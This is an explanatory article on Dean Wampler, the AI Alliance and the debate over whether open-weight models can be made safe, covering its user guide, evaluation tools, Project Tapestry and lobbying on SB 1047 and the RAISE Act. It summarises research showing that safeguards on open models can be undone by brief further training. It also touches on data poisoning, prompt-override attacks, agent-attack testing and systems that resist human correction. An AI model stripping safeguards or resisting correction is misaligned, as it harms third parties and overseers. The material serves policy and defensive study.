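# Dean Wampler and the AI Alliance on trust and safety in open-source AI

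## Who Dean Wampler is and what the AI Alliance does

Dean Wampler is a software engineer and author who heads technology at the AI Alliance, an international coalition of companies, universities and research institutes that promotes open-source artificial intelligence. An AI system is open source if its makers publish enough of its code, data and trained parameters for others to study, change and share it, though people disagree about how much is enough. Since 2024 Wampler has also co-led the Alliance's work on trust and safety, its term for preventing harmful or false output and giving users grounds to rely on a system. This work has produced guides, catalogues of tests and software for running them, mostly for developers who build products on models that others trained.

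### Career and roles

Wampler earned a doctorate in physics at the University of Washington before moving into software. He wrote several books for O'Reilly, including *Programming Scala*, about a language popular for large data systems. According to his speaker biography for MLconf, a machine-learning conference, he worked on machine learning and streaming data (data processed as it arrives) at Lightbend, Anyscale and Domino Data Lab before leading several AI engineering teams at IBM Research. On the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page, his colleagues mention his roots in the communities around Apache Spark, Kafka and Ray, three open-source systems for spreading data or computation over many machines. His talks on AI start by comparing a language model with an ordinary piece of open-source software, a natural comparison for an infrastructure engineer.

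His roles at the Alliance overlap. *AI in the Open* (Wampler, 2024), a slide deck from the coalition's first months, gives his affiliation only as IBM Research and the AI Alliance. The trust and safety group started work that year, and in December 2025 the AI Alliance's *Trust & Safety Working Group* page still listed Wampler of IBM and Joe Spisak of Meta as co-leads. In May 2026 he was also listed as co-lead for the architecture of Project Tapestry, the Alliance's plan to train a model across many institutions. His current title is Head of Technology, as listed on the Alliance's leadership page in late November 2026.

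### A coalition and its interests

IBM and Meta announced the Alliance on 5 December 2023, together with more than fifty other organisations. The founders named in its release included the chip makers AMD and Intel, the model library Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, NASA, CERN, universities from Cornell to Tokyo, and Wampler's former employer Anyscale. That day, Lazzaro (2023) described in *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* how AI developers had split over openness. One side praised the innovation and transparency of open release, and the other objected to open-sourcing technology this powerful. IBM and Meta took the first side. In a joint statement that ran in Fox Business' *Meta, IBM launch international 'AI Alliance' with 50 organizations*, they promised to "pool resources and knowledge to address safety concerns".

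Wampler's slides list the six areas in which the Alliance set out to work:

- education, skills and research
- trust and safety
- tools for building models and applications
- hardware portability, meaning software that runs on more than one maker's chips
- open models and datasets
- policy and regulation

The members had commercial reasons to want this. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, presented the launch as a challenge to the dominant AI companies. Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA were absent. Meta and IBM publish their own models, Llama and Granite, and gain when developers adopt them. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat also sell software and services that other companies use to run models on their own machines, so a good free model enlarges their market. AMD and Intel probably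 want software that does not tie its users to NVIDIA's chips.

The Alliance's work reflects these interests. By December 2024, when the AI Alliance reviewed its first year, its trust and safety guide listed Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, two models that screen the input and output of other models, and its collection of worked examples ran on Granite and Llama. That year it also opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. It objected more generally to laws that hold a model's developer responsible for risks arising in applications other people build on it, a position that suits any company that gives its models away and cannot control their later use. An organisation with these members is hardly a neutral judge of whether open models are safe, but outsiders can run its tools themselves, which makes the tools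 easier to trust than its verdicts.

The AI Alliance had about 80 member organisations in early 2024, according to Wampler's slides. By December it counted more than 140 in 23 countries, with twelve major working groups. The trust and safety group alone had over 230 participants from more than 40 organisations. By mid-2026 the Alliance had 205 member organisations in 29 countries, according to Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*, a notice for a briefing by the Alliance. Many members pay nothing to belong, so these totals measure the Alliance's reach better than its members' effort.

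The Alliance now consists of two non-profit bodies, labelled by paragraphs of the US tax code. The 501(c)(3), called the AI Alliance Community, is charitable and scientific. It charges no membership fee but expects members to contribute resources. Its application for 501(c)(3) tax status was still pending at the end of November 2026, according to a notice on the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page. The 501(c)(6) is an industry association that is funded by fees and works on advocacy, standards and research. Under one published fee scale, a large company pays $50,000 a year. Anchor members, who join by invitation only, pay $75,000 and receive a seat on the steering committee and the right to lead or co-lead a working group.

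IBM has kept a strong influence over both bodies, while Meta's has declined. When the AI Alliance announced the two entities, it named Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, and a representative of Meta as founding co-chairs of the association. By June 2026 the AI Alliance listed Annunziata on both boards and nobody from Meta on either. IBM has meanwhile joined the similarly named Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA launched in July 2026 to share open tools for cyber defence. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) shows that this is a separate organisation.

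### How developers make a model, and which parts they release

Wampler's slides start with ordinary software, where "open" has a settled meaning. A programmer who publishes a Python package writes the source code, runs tests and other quality checks, builds the package and uploads it to a trusted public repository, from which anyone can install it with a single command. The project's owner controls the whole process. The result is open-source because anybody can read the source code.

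Developers of a language model start by filtering and formatting a large amount of data. They also write code, though less than a conventional program would need, mainly to specify how a framework such as PyTorch should train the model. Training replaces the build step of conventional software. The software feeds the data through a network of numerical parameters, called weights, and adjusts the weights in small steps until the model predicts the data well. The result is a very large file of numbers, which the developers put in a repository.

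Somebody usually then tunes the model, which means training it further to change its knowledge or behaviour. Wampler's examples range from modest extra training on text from one field to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the ratings guide the training. He also counts red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad output, as part of this stage. The tuned model goes back into a repository, possibly a different one, and a user downloads it from there and serves it (runs it to answer requests). The only purpose stated for tuning in the slides is better "alignment", which a footnote defines as output that fits the user's goals and contains nothing objectionable. This is narrower than the common usage in safety research, where the word often refers to whether a highly capable system pursues the aims its makers intended.

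An "open" release usually contains only one of these parts, the file of numbers. Wampler says that developers rarely publish the training data or the training code, and that companies offering an "open" model generally mean one without restrictions on its use. Some of these models do have restrictions, though. Meta's licence for Llama required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. A release with only the numbers is usually called an open-weight model. Anyone can download and run it, but its makers have kept back most of what an outsider would need to rebuild it or check how it was made.

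Users can inspect less of an open-weight model than of an open-source program. People can read a program's source code, and scanners can check it for known vulnerabilities. They could do the same with training data and training code if developers released them. Wampler calls the weights a "black box". He concludes that anyone who adopts an open-weight model has to rely on its builder's reputation and test its behaviour thoroughly, both before and after tuning. This testing is less familiar work than it sounds, because a model's output is probabilistic and the same question can produce different answers.

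Missing training data makes a model harder to repair as well as to inspect. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* records Hector Liu of MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, arguing that a government or institution may later need to audit one body of training text or remove its influence from a model, and that this is possible only if the developers can trace the model's behaviour back to its data. The Alliance's leaders have become stricter on this point. *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*, the Alliance's account of a June 2026 event, reports Annunziata as saying that developers of open-weight models typically hide the training data and the process used to produce the models, so the models are not truly open. Llama, which the Alliance promoted throughout its first year, does not meet that standard.

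### Project Tapestry

Tapestry is the Alliance's attempt to open up model training. The AI Alliance (2026) announced it on 8 April, with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who had recently left Meta, as Chief Science Advisor. The chief architect is Christopher Nguyen, who runs the industrial AI company Aitomatic and sits on the Alliance's board. The goal is a shared base model that institutions in many countries train together while each keeps control of its own data. Each institution may then build a "sovereign" model from the base, which it owns outright and adapts to its own language, laws or industry.

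Nguyen calls the design "N+1", meaning any number of participating sites, or nodes, around one core. The core sends the base model to every node. Each node trains its copy on local data and returns the changes in the weights, never the data. After review, the core merges the changes from all the nodes into the base model and sends out the improved version for another round. The design is also meant to protect the participants. Nguyen worries that partners in a joint project can lose what they put in when one company changes its strategy, and he wants the architecture to prevent this so that nobody has to rely on a promise.

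The first result, Milestone Zero, came on 1 September 2026. Four sites took part: BharatGen, which builds models for India's languages; Monash University in Australia; and two others in Sydney and Virginia. They trained and tuned shared models by exchanging weights, without moving any training data. The findings on the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page are mostly about engineering. Halving the number of merges, with total training held constant, made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one and finished its data first, so it incorporated only a couple of its partner's updates. Unequal hardware therefore limited how much the sites could benefit from each other's training. When one site lost its connection, the others continued with the latest update they had.

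The Alliance also published an unsuccessful experiment in which it trained a model further on text grounded in a particular culture. The model's answers to surveys about values changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. Earlier, in June, the Alliance had reported progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture. Claims like that now need evidence of how a model behaves in use, since its survey answers can change without a significant change in behaviour.

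Milestone Zero therefore showed that separate institutions can train a model jointly without pooling their data. It did not test whether a consortium can match the leading laboratories, which is the project's stated goal. The roadmap sets out plans for a small model trained from scratch by the end of 2026, and a frontier-scale effort from the summer of 2027 at the earliest, if computing power, data and capital allow. Tapestry has nonetheless become the Alliance's main public activity. Four of the five newest posts on the Alliance's blog at the end of November 2026 were about the project or sovereign AI, and the Alliance lists raising money for projects such as Tapestry as one purpose of its fee-charging association.

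The report on the planning workshop in Paris on 7 and 8 May 2026 lists Wampler as the project's Architecture Co-lead and summarises his talk, which treated changes to a model's weights much as open-source projects treat changes to code. Maintainers would review each contribution before merging it. The project would keep a versioned history of contributions so that it could withdraw any one of them later, and its decision-making rules would draw on open-source governance.

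At the June event, where the Alliance still listed his affiliation as both itself and IBM, Wampler described dozens of nodes training on data that they cannot legally send abroad. He acknowledged difficulties, including mismatched hardware and the complexity of merging. The most serious one, given what Tapestry promises, is that a model can memorise private data during training, so the data may leave a country in the model's weights even if the data files never do. Wampler said this is why evaluation has to be central to the project. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical site describes provisional work groups, including one that is meant to decide what evidence a participant must produce before anyone accepts a claim that a model is capable, safe or culturally aligned.

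## The argument that open AI can be safe, 2024 to 2026

The AI Alliance started from the premise that open source would work for AI as it had for software. Wampler stated this premise in the slide deck *AI in the Open* and returned to it later that year in another, *Where Is AI Headed?* (2024). The two decks summarize most of his case that open AI can be safe.

### From open software to open AI

Wampler argues that openness matters in AI for "all the reasons open-source software is a win". The reason most relevant to safety is that people can inspect published code and data, which can reveal security flaws in the code and bad content in the data. His examples of bad content are hate speech and copyrighted text. He thinks inspection matters even more in AI because AI gives attackers new ways to attack. In his November talk *The State of AI*, Wampler (2024) gave the example of data poisoning,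 in which somebody plants material in a model's data to make the model less useful or less safe.

Wampler also says that few organisations train a model from scratch. Most tune a good open model, which costs far less. A small model tuned for one application can be good enough, and it costs less and uses less energy than a large one. Developers can also host an open model privately, so they do not have to send confidential material to an outside supplier. Tuning matters for safety in Wampler's sense because the right behaviour depends on the use. An invented detail does no harm in a film script but can do a lot in a legal brief or a cancer scan, and developers who can adjust the model can account for the difference.

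In the last step of the argument, Wampler asks whether a few entities should control AI or whether it should be more widely available. He clearly prefers wider availability, but with limits. The slide with this question is headed "Why Open (as Much as Possible)?", and he sums up the Alliance's technical work as "Maximize access, with safety". Both phrases allow that some models may be too dangerous to release. He gives no test in the slides for recognising such a model, and most of the later dispute is about where that limit lies.

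### What users can inspect

Wampler's argument depends on AI being like software, but he concedes that the two differ in the respect that matters most to it. Most open releases lack the data and code needed for inspection, so their users rely on the builder's reputation and their own tests, as customers of a closed model do.

Even with this concession, open weights have some value for safety. Someone who holds the weights can run as many tests as they like without asking permission, study the model's internal workings, and keep using a version they have tested after its maker moves on to another. A closed provider, by contrast, can change or withdraw a model at any time. These benefits of testing and control are weaker than the benefit Wampler takes from software, where someone reading the code can sometimes find a fault that no test would have triggered. Withers (2024) made a similar argument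 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, saying that open-weight models bring some of the benefits of open-source software but differ from it in important ways.

Little had changed by 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the information about training data that open-source AI should provide according to the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software. In November 2024, Wampler had said that developers keep their training data closed partly because publishing it exposes them to legal risk, especially over copyright. He hoped that shared standards for recording where data came from would help, and pointed to an Alliance project to catalogue datasets with known origins and licences. Full release is possible,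 and Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Wampler's argument about inspection fits that model well but gives much less support to the models that most developers download.

### Copies that nobody can recall

The main objection to open release concerns people who want to do harm, and inspection does little to answer it. A company that serves a closed model can watch how customers use it, block an account, add a filter or switch the model off. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can do none of this for the copies that others run. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's statement that after release there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

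The comparison with software is misleading here. Old copies of a faulty program also stay in circulation, but most users install the repaired version because the fault endangers them. Someone who misuses a model has no reason to replace it, since the fault suits them. The people at risk are third parties, who can't control which version the misuser runs.

Tuning makes the problem worse, because the further training that lets a hospital adapt a model to its patients also lets someone else train away its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Published safeguards have mostly been weak against this. O'Brien and colleagues report that researchers could consistently undo existing ones with several hundred steps of further training or fewer, a tiny amount compared with the original training. The filters on prompts and answers that Wampler recommends do not help either, because they are separate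 software that anyone running the model privately can leave out.

Wampler's slides hardly mention this danger. In the second 2024 talk he defines alignment as output that is useful, secure, factually correct and free of bias, objectionable content and copyrighted material. By November he had moved most of these items, though not usefulness or accuracy, to a separate heading, safety, and listed two security threats: data poisoning and prompts that trick a model into undesirable behaviour. In both, an outsider attacks an honest developer's application. Neither list includes someone who downloads a model to attack others. His argument is therefore mostly about whether a careful developer can build a safe product on an open model, and it doesn't settle whether publishing the model was safe for everyone else.

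Some critics wanted governments to act on the objection. In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, asked for comments on powerful models with widely available weights. In its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the Center for AI Policy recommended keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available and improving forecasts of when highly capable AI might arrive.

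### The risk that openness adds

Defenders of open models reply that any useful technology helps some criminals, so the proper measure is marginal risk, the harm a released model makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and closed models. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton urged the NTIA to base policy on this measure, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a summary of some of the 362 comments. The software company Databricks told the agency that the benefits of open models substantially outweigh their marginal risks. The AI Alliance asked for regulation informed by independent research on how to reliably assess marginal risk, as well as frameworks for managing it.

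The reply is sound in principle, but how much an open model adds depends on what it is compared with. A capable open model may add a lot compared with a search engine. It adds less compared with a closed model of the same ability, mainly the freedom to use that ability without being monitored. The second comparison requires that a closed model reached that ability first, so the gap between open and closed models matters.

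That gap is now a matter of months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Using data on the length of tasks that models can complete, Mozilla estimated a lag of about four and a half months. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart (2026) put it at six to seven months in the October *Epoch Brief*. Barry describes that comparison in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The leading open-weight model in it was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

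These figures support the case for openness. An open release seldom introduces an ability that nobody had before, and security teams get some months with the closed models to find and repair weaknesses. But the short lag also means that closed developers' precautions soon become less effective, because open models reach similar abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. With a lag well under a year, open models have almost certainly passed Opus 4 in general ability. General scores do not show what a model can do in biology, but the marginal-risk reply was easier to make in early 2024, before developers had such worries about their own products.

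Evidence of harm has come mainly from computer crime. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers taking software that security testers wrote to probe their clients' defences and using AI agents to run it against other targets. The agency attributed the speed, scale and low cost of the attacks largely to the wide availability of this software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on someone else's servers.

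Open models are thus part of the problem, according to a government agency that deals with the victims. But the agency also named the illegal resellers, and a ban on open weights would leave them in business. It did not estimate how many attacks used each source. It found that none of the exploited weaknesses was new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Attacks with current tools are noisy and easy to detect, though the agency warned that this may not last.

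A marginal-risk assessment has to count familiar attacks that have become easier as well as new kinds of attack. The NCSC saw an "uplift in capability" from agents that search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run. If an attacker can test every target for the price of testing one, weak defences matter more, even when the attack is familiar. The NCSC's evidence therefore supports the modest conclusion that cheap open models have made familiar attacks more common, and that the harm so far is of a kind defenders know how to prevent.

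### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If nobody can recall a model, its developer has to make it safe before release, in a way that survives tuning. O'Brien and colleagues, from the open-research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested one way to do this. They removed documents containing dangerous knowledge from the training data so that the model would never learn it, rather than teaching a finished model to withhold it.

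The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. They trained one model on all the data. For the others, a program searched every document for a list of terms associated with hazardous biology. More than 90 per cent of documents passed this search. The strictest filter removed everything the program flagged, about 8 per cent of the main training data. A milder filter, used only in the last phase of training, sent the flagged documents to a small language model that kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

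The team measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to dangerous knowledge. The original test was easy to game, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, while random guessing among four options would score 25. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, and made a second version in which a model could not compare the answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general abilities showed no decline.

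The filtered models also resisted the team's deliberate attempts to teach them the missing subject, through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training had resisted. When the team tuned the models on ordinary encyclopaedia text with no harmful content, one of the best existing safeguards soon stopped working, but the filtered models were unaffected. The developers Wampler addresses can therefore lose an open model's protections by tuning it for an innocent product, which is a good reason to test again after tuning, as he advises.

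Filtering does not stop a model from using a fact it never learned if somebody supplies the text, for instance through a search tool. A safeguard added after training helped against this, but none of the defences held when the team combined supplied text with further training. The models were small, had no training as chat assistants and faced only one kind of test. O'Brien and colleagues also admit that 10,000 steps of further training is not many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred can probably run thousands. They expect the scarcity of good training text on dangerous subjects to be the larger obstacle, but did not test this.

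The method also does not seem to work for every kind of bad content. Two other teams had filtered toxic and other harmful text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a few documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. Hate speech, one of Wampler's two examples of what to look for in open data, falls in the second group, so removing it may not make a model safer, though it is still useful to know that a dataset contains it.

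The study also strengthens Wampler's case for open data. Several leading developers say that they filter their training data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed, how, or how well it worked. Outsiders could check such claims if they had the data. But "as much as possible" can mean less than everything, even for researchers committed to openness. This team published its models and training data but withheld the documents its filters had removed, because that collection might itself be hazardous.

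### SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

Wampler's own remarks on regulation are brief. In the November 2024 talk, he described the European Union as moving "(too?) aggressively" and the United States as taking a more measured approach. He called it unfortunate that some American states were pursuing their own rules, citing California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in September.

The Alliance had campaigned for the veto. It argued in a public statement that SB 1047 would place undue burdens on open-source development, limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make everyone more dependent on proprietary systems. It said it supported thoughtful regulation but that this bill did not strike the right balance. The short statement does not discuss the misuse the bill was meant to prevent.

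New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act drew a fuller response. On 10 June 2025, the association that handles the Alliance's advocacy wrote to the leaders of the state legislature to oppose it (AI Alliance, 2025). The letter is signed only in the association's name. Wampler's slide suggests he would have sympathised, but nothing in the letter connects him to it.

The association objected mainly to the responsibility the bill placed on developers. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks from an indefinite range of later uses, and the association read it as making them liable for harm they could not prevent. The association argued that the people who deploy an open model control how it is used. It predicted that developers would respond by barring New York companies from their models, a "de facto ban" that would hurt start-ups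 most. It dismissed the required safety protocol as busywork without clear standards. It also objected that the bill identified risky models by the amount of computation used in training, although smaller and more efficient models already competed with the largest.

The last objection is a good one, and the short lag behind the leading models supports it. But if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, that could justify a wider law as easily as no law. The complaint about responsibility is more awkward for the Alliance, because the case against open release rests on the same fact, that developers cannot control a model after publishing it. The association concluded that developers should not be responsible for what follows, but a critic can conclude that they should take more care before release, since they cannot correct mistakes afterwards. *Deep Ignorance*, which appeared two months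 later, showed that developers can take useful precautions before release, at least for one kind of knowledge. Still, the letter's demand for clear limits on liability is reasonable, because no developer can foresee every use of a general-purpose model.

The legislature passed the bill that June, leaving the decision to Governor Kathy Hochul. The bill's supporters saw its requirements as basic. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that other industry groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, called for a veto. From 23 November the Alliance ran advertisements titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth", according to The Verge's *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (2025). The Verge pointed out that the Alliance's members included New York University, Cornell and other universities.

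In December Hochul sent the legislature a heavily edited version of the bill, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She negotiated with the sponsors and signed the act on 19 December 2025. According to *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, New York became the second state, after California, with a comprehensive law on the safety of the most advanced models. The enacted text did not yet include the changes she had agreed with the sponsors, which needed a further step. The Alliance did not stop the bill, but the governor and the sponsors did not intend to keep the version it had called unworkable.

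## The Trust and Safety User Guide and the tools for evaluating open models

The Alliance was telling legislators that the people who deploy an open model control its use. At the same time, its trust and safety group was writing instructions for those people. The group published the first version of its AI Trust and Safety User Guide, a free website, on 20 May 2024. The version history in the AI Alliance's *How to Contribute to the AI Trust and Safety User Guide* (2024) lists six updates, the latest from 23 November 2025.

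The AI Alliance's *AI Trust and Safety User Guide* is intended for engineers who implement safety measures, product managers who write requirements, and leaders who need to understand the issues. The announcement describes these readers as relatively new to the topic. The guide mostly summarises what other organisations have published. On its home page, the Alliance calls these summaries the heart of the guide and asks for volunteers to expand the advice on applying them.

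The page about the guide credits the working group and names no author. Wampler co-led that group, so he shares responsibility for the guide, but its ideas cannot be attributed to him alone. At least one passage closely matches his talks, where he accepts invented details in creative work but warns against them where users need facts.

### Why the guide relies on testing and filtering

Users avoid AI systems they do not trust, and the AI Alliance's *Introduction to Trust and Safety* argues that trust depends partly on how a system handles safety. It defines safety mainly as preventing "known harms", such as hate speech and leaked proprietary data. It also counts bias, false statements and encouragement to behave unethically as safety problems. The definition excludes speed and carbon footprint, though these matter to users too.

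The group compares safety with computer security. Developers have to think about safety while they gather data, train and tune a model, and build the application, because attempts to "bolt it on" at the end fail. The group concedes that developers can follow this advice only in part, because methods for designing AI systems that avoid harmful output in the first place are "in their infancy". A model can produce hate speech even if its developers filtered hateful text out of the training data, so developers mostly have to test and filter at every stage.

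The guide's closing page says that nobody can yet train models without problems such as hate speech and bomb-making instructions. This still seems right for hate speech, but the filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest an exception for precise, dangerous knowledge.

The guide concentrates on offline testing, done before release, and online testing, done while people use the system. In offline testing, developers run the model through a benchmark, a fixed set of test items that yields a score. In online testing, software checks each prompt before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user, and can block or replace either. Both can use the same evaluator, which the AI Alliance's *Glossary of Terms* defines as a classifier or similar tool that detects risky content. A benchmark gives developers time to choose a different model, but it covers only the situations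 its makers thought of. Online checks cover whatever users type, but they must be fast, and customers are exposed to anything the checks miss.

### What the guide takes from NIST, Meta and MLCommons

The guide takes its approach to managing risk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, which divides the work into four functions. An organisation governs risk by making risk management part of every project, maps how and where people will use the system, measures the risks it finds, and manages incidents when they occur. The AI Alliance's *NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* also covers NIST's seven traits of a trustworthy system: reliability, safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. The most useful idea for a small team is probably tolerance. Risk combines the likelihood of an event with the damage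 it would do, and a team should work first on the events whose consequences it could not accept.

Meta contributes several of the tools that the guide recommends. Besides the Llama Guard filter, these include Code Shield, which catches insecure code written by a model, and CyberSec Eval, a set of cybersecurity benchmarks. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) introduced Llama Guard and CyberSec Eval two days after the Alliance's launch and listed the Alliance as an intended partner. By July 2024, Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) covered Llama Guard 3 and a new tool, Prompt Guard, which protects against prompts that try to override a developer's instructions. The Alliance continued to recommend Llama Guard 2 for some time after that.

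The most detailed list of harms comes from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The AI Alliance's *MLCommons AILuminate* sorts its twelve hazard categories into three groups:

- physical: violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
- non-physical: intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crime, hate and privacy
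- contextual, meaning acceptable in some settings: specialised advice and sexual content

MLCommons tests a model's responses to more than 24,000 prompts across these categories, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). The guide defines the privacy hazard, evidently by mistake, as demeaning people for their personal characteristics, and does not mention the disclosure of private information.

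### A bank's chatbot

The AI Alliance's *Safety for Your AI Systems* sets out five steps for developers of AI systems, such as a chatbot that answers bank customers' questions about accounts and cards.

They begin with the purpose of the system and the harms that matter most for it. A curt answer would annoy a customer, but an invented overdraft fee could cost the customer money and lead to a lawsuit against the bank, and leaking someone's balance would be worse. The bank may also decide that the chatbot should not give investment recommendations, which fall under AILuminate's category of specialised advice. These decisions depend on the country and its customs as well as on the product.

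Next the developers decide where in the system to deal with each harm. They might tune the model on good examples of customer service. They would probably also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in the bank's documents and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can take the fee from the price list. A filter such as Llama Guard can check the model's inputs and outputs. According to the guide, this step will probably take some experimentation, because each safeguard can affect the system's performance.

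The third step is to find a metric for every harm on the list. AILuminate covers hate and investment advice, but none of its twelve categories deals with ordinary factual accuracy, so a model could do well on the whole benchmark and still invent overdraft fees. The bank would have to write its own accuracy tests. The working group warns that impressive numbers can give "a false sense of security" and advises readers to learn what a benchmark leaves out.

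The developers can then use public leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores, to choose a base model. After tuning it, they have to repeat the tests on their own machines, because tuning for better service may have weakened its safeguards. They also test the complete chatbot, because its filters may stop a bad answer from the model, and its retrieval software may give a good model the wrong price list.

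The last step continues for as long as the chatbot is in service. A harmless phrase can become an insult, and customers will find new ways to ask for things the bank does not want to provide. Benchmarks also become less reliable, because published test questions are likely to end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then rise without any improvement in behaviour. If the chatbot's performance drops, the bank can tune the model again, replace it or change the filters.

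This is sensible advice, and a team that followed it would avoid many of the embarrassing failures that make the news. But it is fairly general, so the guide helps the bank decide what to test but not how many made-up fees per thousand answers would be too many.

### Safety as an obstacle to adoption

The guide and Wampler's slides define safety and alignment differently. In the guide's glossary, alignment is the broad term, covering the output's accuracy and usefulness as well as its safety, and the introduction treats false statements as a safety problem. In his November 2024 talk, Wampler separated safety from alignment, which he used for accuracy and usefulness, though he noted that some people consider safety part of alignment. If a bank's chatbot invents a fee, that is a safety problem under the guide's introduction but an alignment problem under the slides. Anyone comparing "safety"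 results across the Alliance's texts therefore needs to know which definition applies.

The motive is much the same in both. Wampler listed alignment and safety among four challenges "blocking successful use of AI", alongside cost, data governance and regulation, and called them the hardest obstacles to wider adoption. The working group mentions regulators, customer satisfaction and damage to a company's reputation. On this view, safety work is worth paying for because companies will not deploy a system that misbehaves and customers will not use one.

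That framing leaves little room for two large topics in AI safety research. One is dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon. The guide touches on this, since both AILuminate and NIST's list of generative AI risks include weapons, but it treats them as one type of bad answer among many. The other is loss of human control, in which a capable system pursues aims its operators did not choose and resists correction. The guide's definitions and recommendations do not address it. The AI Alliance's *Exploring AI Trust and Safety* links to the International AI Safety Report 2025, a survey of advanced AI's capabilities and risks by 100 experts, as a source the guide does not cover in detail.

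There are good reasons for this narrow scope. A bank's product team can stop its chatbot from insulting people, but it can't measure whether a model would help a bioweapons programme and could do little about the result. Working tests and filters also already exist for known harms, and an introduction for beginners can't cover everything. The working group says that most of its concepts would extend to broader definitions of safety.

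The argument against leaving the gravest risks out of the guide for application developers is that nobody in the Alliance's scheme would clearly be responsible for them if responsibility moved from model developers to application developers, as the Alliance urged in New York. The Alliance also includes companies that release models, and they could use guidance on these risks.

Control has also become a more practical matter. Wampler's slides already described agents, systems in which a model runs code and queries databases. An agent can cause harm without writing anything offensive, for example by deleting a customer's records, and a filter on its answers would not detect this. The Alliance has since partly addressed the problem. By March 2026, its *AI Safety, Governance, and Education* listed DoomArena, a framework for simulating attacks on agents. DoomArena tests whether an outsider can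 subvert an agent, but not whether the agent will go wrong by itself.

### What members wanted at the end of 2024

The working group surveyed the Alliance's members in late 2024. Wampler was one of eleven contributors to its report, *The State of Open Source AI Trust and Safety*, by Spisak, Greco and colleagues. The report drew on 110 responses, although its summary refers to 100 members. Respondents rated the importance of safety for their applications at about 8 out of 10 on average, and gave legal concerns as the main reason, ahead of regulation and customer satisfaction. Two thirds had not come across a use that was too risky to deploy. When asked what was missing, respondents most often chose better safety evaluations, because they did not trust the existing benchmarks.

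About half of the respondents came from large companies, although these made up only 19 per cent of the membership. Most respondents were in the United States. The results therefore describe what corporate users of AI wanted in 2024, mainly for chatbots, coding assistants and summaries. Some respondents said the survey should also have asked about autonomous agents.

### The evaluations initiative

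The group had begun work on better evaluations shortly before. The AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety Evaluations* (2024), dated 12 October, set out the plan, and the Alliance relaunched it as the Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Its maintainers were Jonathan Bnayahu and Wampler, both of IBM Research. The AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative* (2025), a slide deck from March, started from the questions of a developer who is not an expert: where to begin, which concerns matter in a given field, and how to run the tests on a private model. The initiative planned four things in response:

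- a taxonomy, or organised list, of everything worth evaluating, combining the lists of MLCommons, IBM and Meta and extending them to performance and the needs of particular industries
- evaluators for the items on the list, including new ones where none existed
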